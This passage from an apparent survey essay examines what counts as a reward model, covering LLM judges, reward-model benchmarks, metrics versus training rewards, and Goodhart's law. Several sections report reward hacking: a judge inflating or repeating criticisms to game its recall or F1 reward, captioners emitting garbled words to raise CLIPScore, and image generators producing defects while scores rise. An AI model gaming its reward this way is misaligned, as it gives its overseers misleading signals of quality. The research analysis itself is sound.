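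The bonus seems to have made more difference when the judge supplied rewards. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO for 100 steps, one using the judge with the bonus and the other using the verdict-only judge. To turn pairwise verdicts into scores, they ran a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after its second loss. For eight answers, this takes 14 or 15 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair once. Four other AI models compared the two copies' answers. On average, the copy trained with the bonus judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its lead ranged from about 5 points with one evaluator to 23 with another, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Its answers were also shorter than the other copy's, so the evaluators probably weren't just favouring length.

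The team also used critiques as feedback without turning them into numbers. The judge selected two answers and a trained critic commented on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, with instructions to change only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a coding test, the new answers passed 87.2% of the time with the bonus judge's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's, compared with 77.1% for the original model alone. Because Gemini is much stronger than the model that wrote the first answers, the gap between the two critics is better evidence of the critiques' effect than the gain over the original. This is a practical reason to include critiques among the outputs in the functional definition, since here the text itself guided the revisions.

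The judge also learned to exploit its own reward during training, before it had scored any answers for a policy. When an early version of the reward measured only recall, the judge produced too many criticisms, since each extra one might match something the human had written. Under the F1 score, long training runs led it to repeat the same criticism, and the team had to instruct the comparing model to check for repetition.

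### Whether every capable model is a reward model

The ability to judge answers isn't enough to make a model a reward model. Any capable chatbot can rate an answer when instructed to, so the term would cover every capable model and be useless. The judge also doesn't have to be a separate system, since Wu lists "self-rewarding", in which a language model critiques its own outputs, as a source of automated feedback.

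The objection also has a theoretical version. Pan and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Li and colleagues that a general reward model is already latent in any language model trained to predict the next token. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Under that assumption, the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens also indicate how much long-term reward each would bring, so a developer can calculate a reward from them without further training. That is a strong assumption for text collected from the web, and even if it holds, the proof shows only that a reward model could be extracted from any such language model.

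The reply to both versions starts with what actually does the judging. A bare model returns no reward. It needs instructions that say what to judge and how, and someone needs a rule for turning its output into a reward:

reward = g(M(i, x, y₁, …, y_N))

M is the model, i is the instructions and g is the parsing rule. Changing any of the three can change the reward. For example, GPT-4o may choose A when instructed to prefer the more accurate answer, but B when instructed to prefer the shorter one. Bai and colleagues account for this in their definition by having a reward model take an evaluation protocol as well as the task and the output.

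AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, a guide for cloud customers training those models, describes reward functions by what they do, which is to evaluate responses and provide feedback for training. To use a model as the judge, a customer selects one, writes instructions, and defines criteria and scoring guidelines. The service then converts this configuration into a function that it runs during training. Two customers can select the same model and end up with different reward functions, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what trained the policy.

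The other part of the reply is that a model that can supply rewards is a reward model only when it is used to supply them. GPT-4o can supply rewards, but it isn't a reward model while it is helping someone plan a holiday. The proof by Li and colleagues also concerns what a model can do, since a developer would still have to calculate the latent reward and use it to train or select something.

The definition seems better if it counts any system that someone has set up to supply feedback, whether or not it is running. Taken strictly, it would mean that InstructGPT's scorer stopped being a reward model whenever nobody was running it, which is odd, since a fire extinguisher is still a fire extinguisher if nobody ever uses it. Under the broader definition, the scorer counts because OpenAI built it to supply feedback. GPT-4o counts once a researcher has combined it with a judging prompt and a parsing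 rule for the same purpose, but GPT-4o in general does not. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is part of a reward model.

Wu's definition also excludes anything that merely supplies a number as the reward, because it requires a reward model to evaluate the output. Wu cites a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that random and incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some language models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A policy's improvement in training therefore doesn't prove that anything judged its answers. Under Wu's definition, a random number generator is not a reward model, because its numbers don't depend on the answer. A model that consistently prefers wrong answers still counts as a very bad reward model, because its scores depend on the content of the answers. The definition has to include bad reward models, since otherwise nobody could say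 that a reward model had failed.

### The mugs, a unit test and a human rater

In the mug example, the reward model consists of GPT-4o, the judging prompt and the script that reads the letter. If the script passes the verdict to GRPO as a reward of 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, the answers' advantages are 1 and −1, and the policy becomes more likely to say that two mugs are upright.

Suppose a bug in the researcher's code removes the photo from each request. GPT-4o may still choose a letter, but it has to guess which answer sounds more plausible. The combination still serves as a reward model, but a much worse one, because its rewards no longer depend on the mugs. The researcher couldn't detect the bug from a record that lists the reward model only as "GPT-4o", but would see that the photos were missing in a record of the full requests.

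Wu's broad definition covers unit tests because they evaluate an output, by running code and checking the result, and return a pass or fail. Wu's default usage and the definition in Liu and colleagues' survey both exclude them. Pan and colleagues also separate rule-based rewards from reward models, which they describe as learned functions.

AWS groups code-based graders and model judges under the heading "reward functions". It seems best to use "reward function" for anything that fills the role and "reward model" only when a model does the judging. The distinction is useful because the two tend to fail differently. A unit test misses anything its author didn't think to check, while a model may respond to things nobody intended, such as the length of an answer. A single reward function can also contain both code-based checks and a model judge, since AWS lets customers write functions that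 combine several criteria and call other models. In that case the model, with its instructions, is a reward model inside a larger reward function.

A person could also look at the photo and choose answer A. If the researcher used that choice directly as the reward, the person would be doing what GPT-4o does in the example, and the function R would describe both equally well. Wu treats human feedback as a source of rewards, often as data for training a reward model. But the broad definition also allows rewards that come directly from a source of feedback, and it does not clearly rule out a person.

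The word "model" excludes a person who rates answers directly, even though that person supplies rewards. In both Leike's proposal and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, people's judgements of outputs reached the policy only through a trained model. If a researcher later trains a scorer on the person's choices, or puts the person's criteria into a prompt for GPT-4o, the result is a reward model that imitates the person's judgement.

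## Reward models defined by the benchmarks that test them

A system can enter a reward model benchmark if it shows which of two or more responses it prefers, by a method that the benchmark's developers accept. It does not need a score head or a role in a training pipeline. The benchmark then uses the system's accuracy to measure how good a reward model it is. None of the five benchmark papers below defines reward models this way, and some give a narrower definition. But their results tables label particular systems "reward models", so the entry rules work as a definition in practice.

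### Reading a preference from each type of system

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Of these, 358 are ordinary chat prompts, 456 are harder ones with trick questions or subtly wrong responses, 740 are on safety, and 1,431 are on mathematics and code. In many of the code pairs, the correct and buggy programs differ by only a token or two. A system gets a pair right by preferring the chosen response, so guessing gets about half right. Older preference test sets also count towards the final score, at half the weight of each other section. The team writes that when one answer is verifiably better, "a good reward model will choose the correct one 100% of the time".

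| Type of system | What it produces | How the testers read its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (the paper's term for a scorer) | A score for each response | The higher score wins |
| DPO-trained chat model | The probability of each response, under the model and under its reference model | The higher ratio of the two probabilities wins |
| Prompted language model | A written judgement between the two responses | The response it favours wins |

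For a DPO-trained model, the testers can ignore β and Z(x) because they need only the order of the two implied rewards. But they need the right reference model, which some developers don't clearly document. When Lambert and colleagues left it out for 14 models and compared the raw probabilities, average scores fell by 4.5 to 18 points. With a similar but wrong reference model, scores dropped to about chance. The score of a DPO-trained model therefore depends on two models, although the results table names only one.

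The RewardBench paper describes reward models as the product of "copying the original language model and training it on labeled preference data". GPT-4o, a general assistant, doesn't fit that description, yet it appears in a column headed "Reward Model" along with GPT-4 and several versions of Claude and Gemini. A footnote limits the term "generative reward modeling" to judgements that help produce a training signal, and uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for the general practice. Running RewardBench doesn't train a model, so by the footnote's definition none of the prompted models was doing generative reward modelling during the benchmark.

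### Four responses and several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score that guessing can earn. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct and three incorrect responses, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that had not appeared in earlier tests. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains: factuality (475 prompts), precise instructions (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), staying on topic (495) and ties (102). A ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as one about staying on topic.

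As in the first test, a trained scorer scores each response. The team tested prompted models in two ways. In one, the model saw all four responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response alone from 1 to 10, and the team treated the ratings as rewards. If the correct response tied with one incorrect response for the highest rating, the model earned half a point. Ties were common because the prompted models tended to give several responses the same rating. The table reports the better result of the two methods, so each prompted model had two attempts and each trained scorer had only one.

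The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A scorer should rate every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and a wrong answer 1.0. Red and green are only 0.4 apart, and green is 1.6 above the wrong answer, so the scorer does well on both counts. If green got 1.5, the order would still be correct, but green would be 1.5 below red and only 0.5 above the wrong answer, so the scorer's benchmark result would be lower.

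A judge that only names the best response can't be tested on the ties cases. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of judges that choose the best of four responses, therefore leaves out all 102 of them and uses the other 1,763 cases. The same language model could attempt the ties cases if it were prompted for ratings instead. Whether a system can be tested thus depends partly on its prompt, and sometimes on its provider. Malik and colleagues note that the safety filters of some API services may have blocked some of their requests.

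They write that a reward model is generally "trained to output a scalar value" from preference data. But their table of top models ranks trained scorers alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which they prompted as judges and distinguished only by an asterisk after the name.

### The systems that multimodal benchmarks admit

The multimodal benchmarks started from prompted judges. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls VLMs "vision-language generative reward models" when developers use them to assess responses automatically. This description requires neither a score head nor training on preferences. The 16 systems in the main comparison are all general VLMs with a standard judging prompt. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested two versions of an open VLM that its developers had trained as critics, one to score single answers and the other to compare pairs. They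 reported that comparison only for the cases where they could extract a score from the first critic's text.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) give the most explicit definition in *Multimodal RewardBench*. They write that a reward model "takes a prompt and one or more responses as input" and scores or ranks them according to human preferences such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. They name two common types, regression-based models, which have a score head, and models prompted as judges. They tested only the second type because, they say, it "can be easily constructed using any VLM" and is more widely available, but they write that their benchmark can evaluate "any type of reward models". BaseReward's developers later tested their scorer on the same benchmark, which supports this claim.

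*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2026) extends the test to omni models, whose responses can include images. It describes reward models mainly by their uses, which include assessing data quality and supplying feedback in reinforcement learning. It also lists evaluation as a use, saying that reward models "enable scalable evaluation that tracks model performance and surfaces systematic weaknesses". Its conclusion refers to "current omni reward models, particularly the latest Gemini 3 Pro", which is a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

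Hu and colleagues also tested the widest range of systems: 15 prompted VLMs and eight automatic evaluators, six of which were trained on human preferences. The other two are CLIPScore, which measures how closely an image matches a text, and VQAScore, which scores an image using a VLM's output probabilities. Hu and colleagues discuss all eight under the heading of supervised reward models, although elsewhere they call VQAScore a task-specific metric. Most of the eight could be used on only a small part of the benchmark. The team found no evaluator designed for responses that mix text and images, and it tested a scorer of edited images only on edits that start from a single image, because the scorer was trained only on those.

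### How the developers chose the pairs

| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,250 | 5,211 | 4,000 |
| Content | 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning, 183 general | 1,200 visual question answering, 1,096 reasoning, 1,008 safety, 654 general preference, 630 knowledge, 623 general correctness | 1,000 each for text-to-image, image editing, mixed text and images, and reasoning |
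| Sources | 7 datasets | 11 datasets | 21 tasks, old and new |
| Labels | Existing or AI-drafted, then checked by people | Experts for long responses, answer keys for the rest | Three annotators per item |
| Order of responses | Random, with a majority vote over five runs | Random | Both orders, each counted |

(The Multimodal RewardBench paper prints 1,098 for reasoning, but the parts add up to 1,096, which also fits the total.)

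Li and colleagues wanted the pairs of responses in VL-RewardBench to stay difficult. They took pairs from existing preference data on general requests and on hallucination, where a response describes things that aren't in the image. Four small VLMs judged each pair three times, and the team kept the 3,785 pairs that all four consistently got wrong. Human checks reduced these to 932. The 318 reasoning pairs came from a different process, without the small-VLM filter.

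The filter has a large effect on the scores. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, but 51.1% on the reasoning pairs. The low score doesn't mean it usually prefers hallucinated answers, because the team had selected the pairs to be hard for it. When the team tested judges on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore measures performance on unusually hard cases, not the share of verdicts a judge would get right while a policy trains.

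For the three image-producing tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, the filter worked almost the other way round. Nine VLMs judged each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, meaning 17 or more of the 18. They call these pairs easy, and most probably were. But the filter ran before people labelled the pairs, so it would also have removed those on which nearly every judge made the same mistake, which are the kind VL-RewardBench collects. All nine VLMs were also evaluated on the final benchmark, and the filter may have lowered their scores relative to those of models not used for filtering.

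Yasunaga and colleagues controlled for style instead. For knowledge and mathematics questions, they sampled ten responses from a single VLM and paired one that reached the right answer with one that didn't, so a judge couldn't succeed just by picking the response from the model that writes better. They dropped about 20% of the prompts because all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong. They then removed 40% of the remaining pairs because experts found that the "correct" response had reached its answer through flawed reasoning.

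The visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench are much simpler. The developers took the correct short answer from an existing dataset and generated a wrong one, so the question about the mugs might come with the responses "2" and "3". Preferring "2" takes little more than counting the mugs. These pairs and the safety questions, which also have short answers, make up 2,208 of the benchmark's 5,211 pairs, or 42%. A VLM that is good at answering questions about images could do well on them even if it is not very good at assessing a long response.

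### Who decides which response is better

Every benchmark score measures agreement with someone's labels. For the general and hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, graduate students checked the labels that came with the data and discarded doubtful cases. For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people verified them. GPT-4o had also written some of the responses, and it achieved the highest reasoning score of the 16 models tested. The human checks make a serious distortion less likely, but they don't rule out a small advantage for GPT-4o. RewardBench 2 has a similar overlap in its factuality domain, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree on which responses were accurate.

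Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts in mathematics and in each of the 30 academic subjects the knowledge questions covered. For general requests, three annotators marked each response in a pair as correct or incorrect and said which was better. A pair tests correctness if the majority found only one response correct, and preference if the majority found both correct or both incorrect. The preference pairs matter for the definition because a program with an answer key could judge the correctness pairs but not these.

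In Multimodal RewardBench 2, three annotators rated each pair of generated images or mixed responses on a seven-point scale. The team removed pairs with widely differing ratings, an average near the middle of the scale or a tied vote, which left about half of the 5,900 pairs. The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the remaining pairs. For reasoning, the better response had to have the right answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted, while the worse one had either a wrong answer or reasoning that all three rejected.

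Such strict selection makes the labels reliable, but it limits the benchmark to cases on which people clearly agree. A policy in training will also produce pairs that annotators would disagree on, and the benchmark can't measure how a judge handles them.

### Two worked scores

On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o chose correctly in 49.1% of the general pairs, 67.6% of the hallucination pairs and 70.5% of the reasoning pairs. The three categories can count equally, or each can count in proportion to its size:

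plain average = (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4

weighted average = (183 × 49.1 + 749 × 67.6 + 318 × 70.5) / 1,250 = 65.6

The second figure is 65.8% in the paper's results table and 65.4% in its abstract, both slightly different from the calculated value. Li and colleagues recommend the plain average because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the set and would otherwise dominate the result.

The choice between overall accuracy and the plain average can decide whether a trained scorer looks better than a prompted judge. In the results table, the scorer that Zang and colleagues built ties with GPT-4o at 65.8% on overall accuracy but leads it by 7.6 points on the plain average.

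As a second example, suppose a judge on Multimodal RewardBench 2 always picks whichever response comes first. The testers show it each pair in both orders, so it is right when the better response comes first and wrong when it comes second. Over the 1,000 pairs for a task, it gets 1,000 of 2,000 verdicts right, or exactly 50%. If it could declare ties and always did so, it would score zero, because people preferred one response in every remaining pair.

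A judge can score above 50% and still have a strong position bias. Suppose one judge picks the better response in 40% of pairs regardless of order, and picks whichever response comes first in the other 60%. It is right in half of those, so its accuracy is 70%. A second judge also scores 70% if it is right in both orders for 70% of pairs and wrong in both orders for the rest. A developer using the first judge as a source of reward could run it in both orders and discard the conflicting verdicts. The second judge's mistakes would look like confident verdicts and would push the policy in the same wrong direction every time. If a pair counted only when both verdicts were right, the first judge would score 40% and the second 70%.

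### The case for defining reward models by a test

Anyone can download the pairs from a public benchmark, inspect the labels and test a new system. RewardBench improved on the older preference test sets that developers often relied on, where accuracy was unlikely to exceed 60–70%, according to Lambert and colleagues, because the human annotators disagreed. Benchmarks can also reveal tendencies that a description of the architecture wouldn't, and an auditor would want to know about these in any judge, with or without a score head. On RewardBench, for example, one Qwen chat model with 14 billion parameters preferred the refusal for 93% of dangerous requests but the helpful response for only 41.6% of harmless requests that contained alarming words.

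Developers also need different types of system to be tested on the same pairs so that they can choose between them. A developer who wants to train a policy to answer questions about photos might use a trained scorer or a prompt to GPT-4o, and a benchmark that included only one of these couldn't help them choose.

The comparisons are less exact than a single ranking makes them look. Some prompted models on RewardBench have no result for the older test sets, so their final score averages only the other four sections. ArmoRM, the top scorer, scores 89.0% with the older sets and would score 90.8% without them. RewardBench 2 reports the better of two prompting methods, and some evaluators in Multimodal RewardBench 2 were tested on only part of a task. These are problems with particular tables, and more careful reporting could fix most of them.

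### Whether a list of entrants gives a criterion

The list of models in a benchmark mainly reflects convention. Yasunaga's team tested only prompted VLMs because they were easy to obtain, which doesn't mean that VLMs with score heads aren't reward models. Similarly, adding CLIPScore to a table doesn't change what CLIPScore is. Researchers can even apply the term retroactively, as when Wu counts one study among the earliest reward model benchmarks because language models "can naturally function as generative reward models". If the only reason for calling GPT-4o a reward model is that it appears in such tables, the tables aren't evidence that it is one.

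A benchmark's definition of a reward model is best read as its entry rule, since the list of entrants only shows which systems have been tested so far. A system qualifies if a fixed method of reading its output gives a preference between any two responses of the relevant kind. People can check this without knowing which systems have entered. The rule explains why a scorer, a DPO-trained model with its reference model, and a prompted GPT-4o belong in one table. Scorers would also have qualified for Multimodal RewardBench before anyone had tested one there.

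This answers the objection that the rule is arbitrary, but the rule is too broad. RewardBench's tables allow for a random model as a baseline, and a script that always prefers the longer response could be scored too. It would probably do badly, since Lambert's team made the chosen responses about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. Requiring a minimum accuracy wouldn't help. Gemini models that scored above 95% on random pairs did far worse on the filtered ones, so whether a model passed would depend on how hard the developers had made the test.

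The rule also excludes too much. A critic that points out errors without choosing between responses can guide revisions, as the functional definition allows, but it outputs no preference for the benchmarks to test. Wu describes separate benchmarks for critiques. A text-only scorer qualifies on RewardBench 2 but can't process the photo in a multimodal pair, so whether it counts as a reward model would depend on which benchmark was used.

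It seems better to treat a system's entry in a benchmark as evidence that it could serve as a reward model. This matches the footnote in RewardBench, which names the practice according to how the judgements are used. A row for GPT-4o then means that GPT-4o, with a particular prompt and way of reading its answer, is a candidate for supplying rewards. Its accuracy is some evidence of how well it would do so, although *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse training results.

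## The case for keeping training rewards and evaluation metrics apart

Functional definitions of reward models differ on whether evaluation counts as a use. The wider definition covers anything whose judgements are used for training or evaluation. It would therefore include every automatic metric, meaning any method that scores outputs so that researchers can report how good a system is.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics do the same task but that neither can replace the other. Both score the quality of generated content, and their developers want the scores to match human judgement. Researchers have often moved a system from one role to the other. Between 2016 and 2018, several teams trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems directly on metrics that count the words an output shares with a human-written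 reference. The systems sometimes learned to produce the right words in text that wasn't fluent. Later, researchers validated a learned metric called BLEURT in a competition for translation metrics and then tested it as a reward model.

Gehrmann thinks researchers in the two fields have since lost touch, and checked this with a citation analysis. For each year from 2021 to 2025, he took up to 300 papers per field and sorted the papers they cited by words in the title or abstract, such as "metric" for evaluation and "reward" or "policy" for reward models. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to other reward model papers. The keywords are crude, and Gehrmann advises caution about the exact figures. A cited paper on judging summaries counts for neither field if its title and abstract contain none of the chosen words,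 so the true share of crossing citations is probably higher. A low share also doesn't show that the fields are building different things, because researchers can build the same thing without citing each other.

### Metrics and judges on each other's tests

Gehrmann also ran two small experiments. One used the translation part of RewardBench-M, a multilingual reward model benchmark in which a judge picks the translation that people rated higher. He ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard pairs and compared it with the two models that had done best on them.

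| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi is clearly ahead on English to Chinese and about level with Aya on translations into German. It is well behind on Chinese to English, and its average over all four directions is the lowest, at 68% against about 72% for each of the others. Every result is a whole percentage, which suggests roughly 100 pairs per direction. If so, the six-point lead on English to Chinese is a difference of about six pairs.

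The other experiment used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements of summaries. Gehrmann gave several general models the same instructions as the human annotators and asked whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. The best model's answers correlated at 0.50 with the human labels. A metric that SEAHORSE's developers had fine-tuned on their own data reached 0.59. The metric had an advantage because it could learn the habits of these particular annotators, and Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the annotation may explain part of the gap. He also cites a study with a similar setup that found the opposite result.

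Both experiments compare a specialised model with general models that were only prompted. The SEAHORSE metric was trained on human labels, so it is closer to the construction-based definition of a reward model than GPT-5 is. The results suggest that a small specialised model can still be worth having for a narrow task. If anything, they favour the view that rewards and metrics are the same, because each system could be run on the other's test. They don't reveal a difference between the two, so the case for separation has to rest on Gehrmann's arguments.

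### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is Gehrmann's main reason for saying of metrics and reward models that "one cannot be used to replace the other".

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a judge scores images, and

score = quality + error

where quality and error are unrelated and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For images picked at random, the errors cancel out and the average score is right. Now suppose a developer generates eight images per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The winners' average score is about 2.0, but their average quality is only about 1.0. The rest is error, because the selection favours images that the judge overrates just as much as images that are good. The winners really are better than a random image, but the judge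 reports twice the true improvement.

A different judge with equally large but unrelated errors would give the same winners the correct average of 1.0. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be 1.5. So a separate judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

Reinforcement learning can cause a worse problem than this, because it changes what the policy produces. Gehrmann points out that a judge may match human preferences on typical inputs but diverge from them on rare ones, and training can push a policy towards producing those rare inputs. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising, as happened to the summaries of Stiennon's team under heavy optimisation.

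The model above applies even without training, though. A team that saves eight versions of an image generator and releases the one that scores best on a metric has made the same kind of selection, and that score will tend to overstate the released version's quality. Gehrmann raises a similar worry about leaderboards, where developers may fit their systems to whatever the test measures. What matters is therefore whether anyone has optimised against a score, which only roughly matches the distinction between training and evaluation.

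### Breadth and company policy

Gehrmann also argues that a training reward needs breadth. Metrics tend to measure one aspect of quality, such as whether an article supports its summary, while the reward model for a general chatbot has to score whatever users might ask for. A scoring model gives poor guidance on inputs outside its range. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) reports that rewards based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, didn't work for drawings made of rectangles, spirals and curves, which look very different from the natural images CLIP was trained on. A prompted VLM gave a much stronger training signal.

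But how broad a reward must be depends on the task. A team training a system only to translate can use a translation judge, and anyone evaluating a general chatbot needs a judge as broad as the one that trained it.

Rewards can also encode one organisation's policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. Gehrmann concludes that such reward models can't be compared with one another, and he doubts that general reward model benchmarks are much use for them. A metric, however, should mean the same thing everywhere, so that outsiders can understand and compare results. This seems right for published metrics, but a bank that trains its chatbot not to recommend shares will also want to test whether it still recommends them, and that test has to apply the bank's own policy.

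A natural reply to all of these arguments is that they concern how someone uses a judge, not what the judge is. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) writes a reward model as a function r(x, c), which scores an image x for a prompt c. A developer can use it to keep the best of several finished images or to train the generator that makes them, and a researcher could average its scores and publish the result. The function is the same in all three cases.

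The reply is effective against the view that metrics and reward models are different kinds of network. It is weaker against the functional definition, which classifies systems by their use and so ought to record a difference in use. It seems best to name the role separately for each policy, because one judge can be the reward model for one image generator and a metric for another. The "or" in "training or evaluation" causes trouble when people take it to mean that the judge can do both for the same generator.

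### CLIPScore and VQAScore

A metric can easily change roles. For example, the results of Multimodal RewardBench 2 include two image scores that were not originally reward models.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade image captions without collecting human-written ones for comparison. They used CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images and captions from the web to give matching pairs similar vectors. It turns the image into one vector, v, and the caption into another, c. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

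CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

In practice the cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 spreads the scores between 0 and 1. CLIPScore agreed with one set of expert ratings slightly better than the best earlier metric, which, unlike CLIPScore, needed human captions. Hessel and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that others try CLIPScore as a reward in reinforcement learning.

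CLIP is poor at telling who does what to whom. It tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", as Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, point out. Their alternative, VQAScore, gives the image to a model that answers questions about pictures and reads off a probability:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[text]'? Please answer yes or no.")

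For the prompt "three mugs, one lying on its side", the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a correct picture and 0.2 for a picture of three upright mugs, and these probabilities are the scores. The calculation is almost the same as in GenRM, which its developers proposed as a reward model.

VQAScore was soon used as a reward too. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used it to pick the best of three to nine generated images, which raised the ratings people gave them. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) used a version of it to train BAGEL, an omni model with 14 billion parameters. They first compared six possible rewards on images BAGEL had made. Only VQAScore clearly separated successes from failures, while CLIPScore gave most images similar scores. The team then trained BAGEL on about 357,000 of its own samples,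 giving more weight to those that scored well. BAGEL's score on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Training on the same samples without the weights raised it to only 0.79, so the reward seems to have helped. The team could make this case because it evaluated BAGEL on four separate benchmarks instead of with VQAScore.

### Training and grading with the same judge

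*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) tested the suggestion in the CLIPScore paper. With CLIPScore as the only reward, a captioning model's CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860, but its score on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Part of the fall was harmless, since the new captions mentioned details that the human ones left out. But some captions were also garbled, including one about parked planes that ended in "motion position area motionn". CLIP had never been trained to model language, so the reward did little to discourage this. When the researchers added a reward for grammar, CLIPScore dropped to 0.793 and CIDEr recovered to 71.0. Choosing between the two versions by CLIPScore would therefore have meant picking the one with the garbled endings.

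The same thing happens with generated images. Chachy, Yariv and Benaim (2025), in *RewardSDS*, steered the generation of images with one reward model at a time and then graded the results with all three. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had played no part in the steering, rate the images from 1 to 10. (CLIPScore is on a different scale here.)

| Reward used for steering | Gemini's rating | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore |
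|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.74 | 0.59 | 5.42 | 27.93 |
| CLIPScore | 6.92 | 0.78 | 5.49 | 28.96 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.83 | 0.64 | 5.67 | 27.30 |
| ImageReward | 7.19 | 1.21 | 5.54 | 28.84 |

Each reward model gives its highest rating to the images it steered, so the winner depends on which model does the grading. Gemini rates the images steered by ImageReward highest, though the gap is small and the comparison covers only 25 prompts. It also rates all three steered sets above the unsteered one, so the improvements were at least partly real, as in the model with eight images. But the reward models' own scores can't show how much of each gain is real.

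Optimising for a metric sometimes raises the score without improving the output. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edited a photo of a face to add sunglasses. Optimising for CLIPScore raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Another method did add them, and that image scored only 0.271. This is a single example, but it shows that a grader using CLIPScore could score a failed edit well above a successful one. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the target metric that the method optimises alongside validation metrics that it doesn't optimise. In one test on three images, their strongest setting barely improved the target metric any further, while all three validation metrics got worse.

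Developers can make a reward harder to exploit. *AR-GRPO* (2025), for instance, rounds CLIP's score to one of three values so that the policy isn't rewarded for tiny increases. That may protect the training, but it doesn't make the score a fair way to evaluate the trained model.

Evaluating with a different metric from the training reward doesn't always reveal defects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with several different rewards. Each run mostly improved on scores of the same kind as its reward, and runs that got better at placing the right objects got worse on scores for aesthetics and human preference. Under every reward, the generator also produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such defects. HPS,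 a model of human preferences, scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A team that trained on HPS and evaluated with the detector could therefore have missed these defects.

Judges often make the same mistakes because they are built on the same model. HPS, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score are all built on CLIP, so grading an HPS-trained generator with PickScore or the Aesthetic Score is a weaker check than it appears. Judges from different companies may also share mistakes. In Gehrmann's test on summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while SEAHORSE's human raters had agreed only 73%.

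Hong and colleagues prompted a VLM to look for the defects, and this judge preferred the clean image in about 80% of the pairs. They then added the judge to the training reward, so the generator was optimized for its score too. They used a separate benchmark, WISE, to check whether the images had improved. With the new judge, the HPS-trained generator's realism score on WISE rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

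## Whether the definitions hold for images, video and actions

A "multimodal" reward model can be one that scores text about an image, one that scores images or videos generated by another model, or one that scores a recording of what a robot or other agent did. These three uses raise problems for different parts of the definitions.

| What the model judges | What goes in | What usually comes out | What needs rewording |
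|---|---|---|---|
| Text about an image | An image, a question and one or more written answers | A score, a choice or a critique | Almost nothing, as long as "prompt" includes images |
| A generated image or video | A prompt, sometimes a source image, and one or more generated images or videos | A score or a choice | "Answer" has to become "output" |
| A recorded course of action | An instruction and a recording | A rating of progress or success | "Output" has to include its effects, and "preference" has to include ratings |

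### Text about an image

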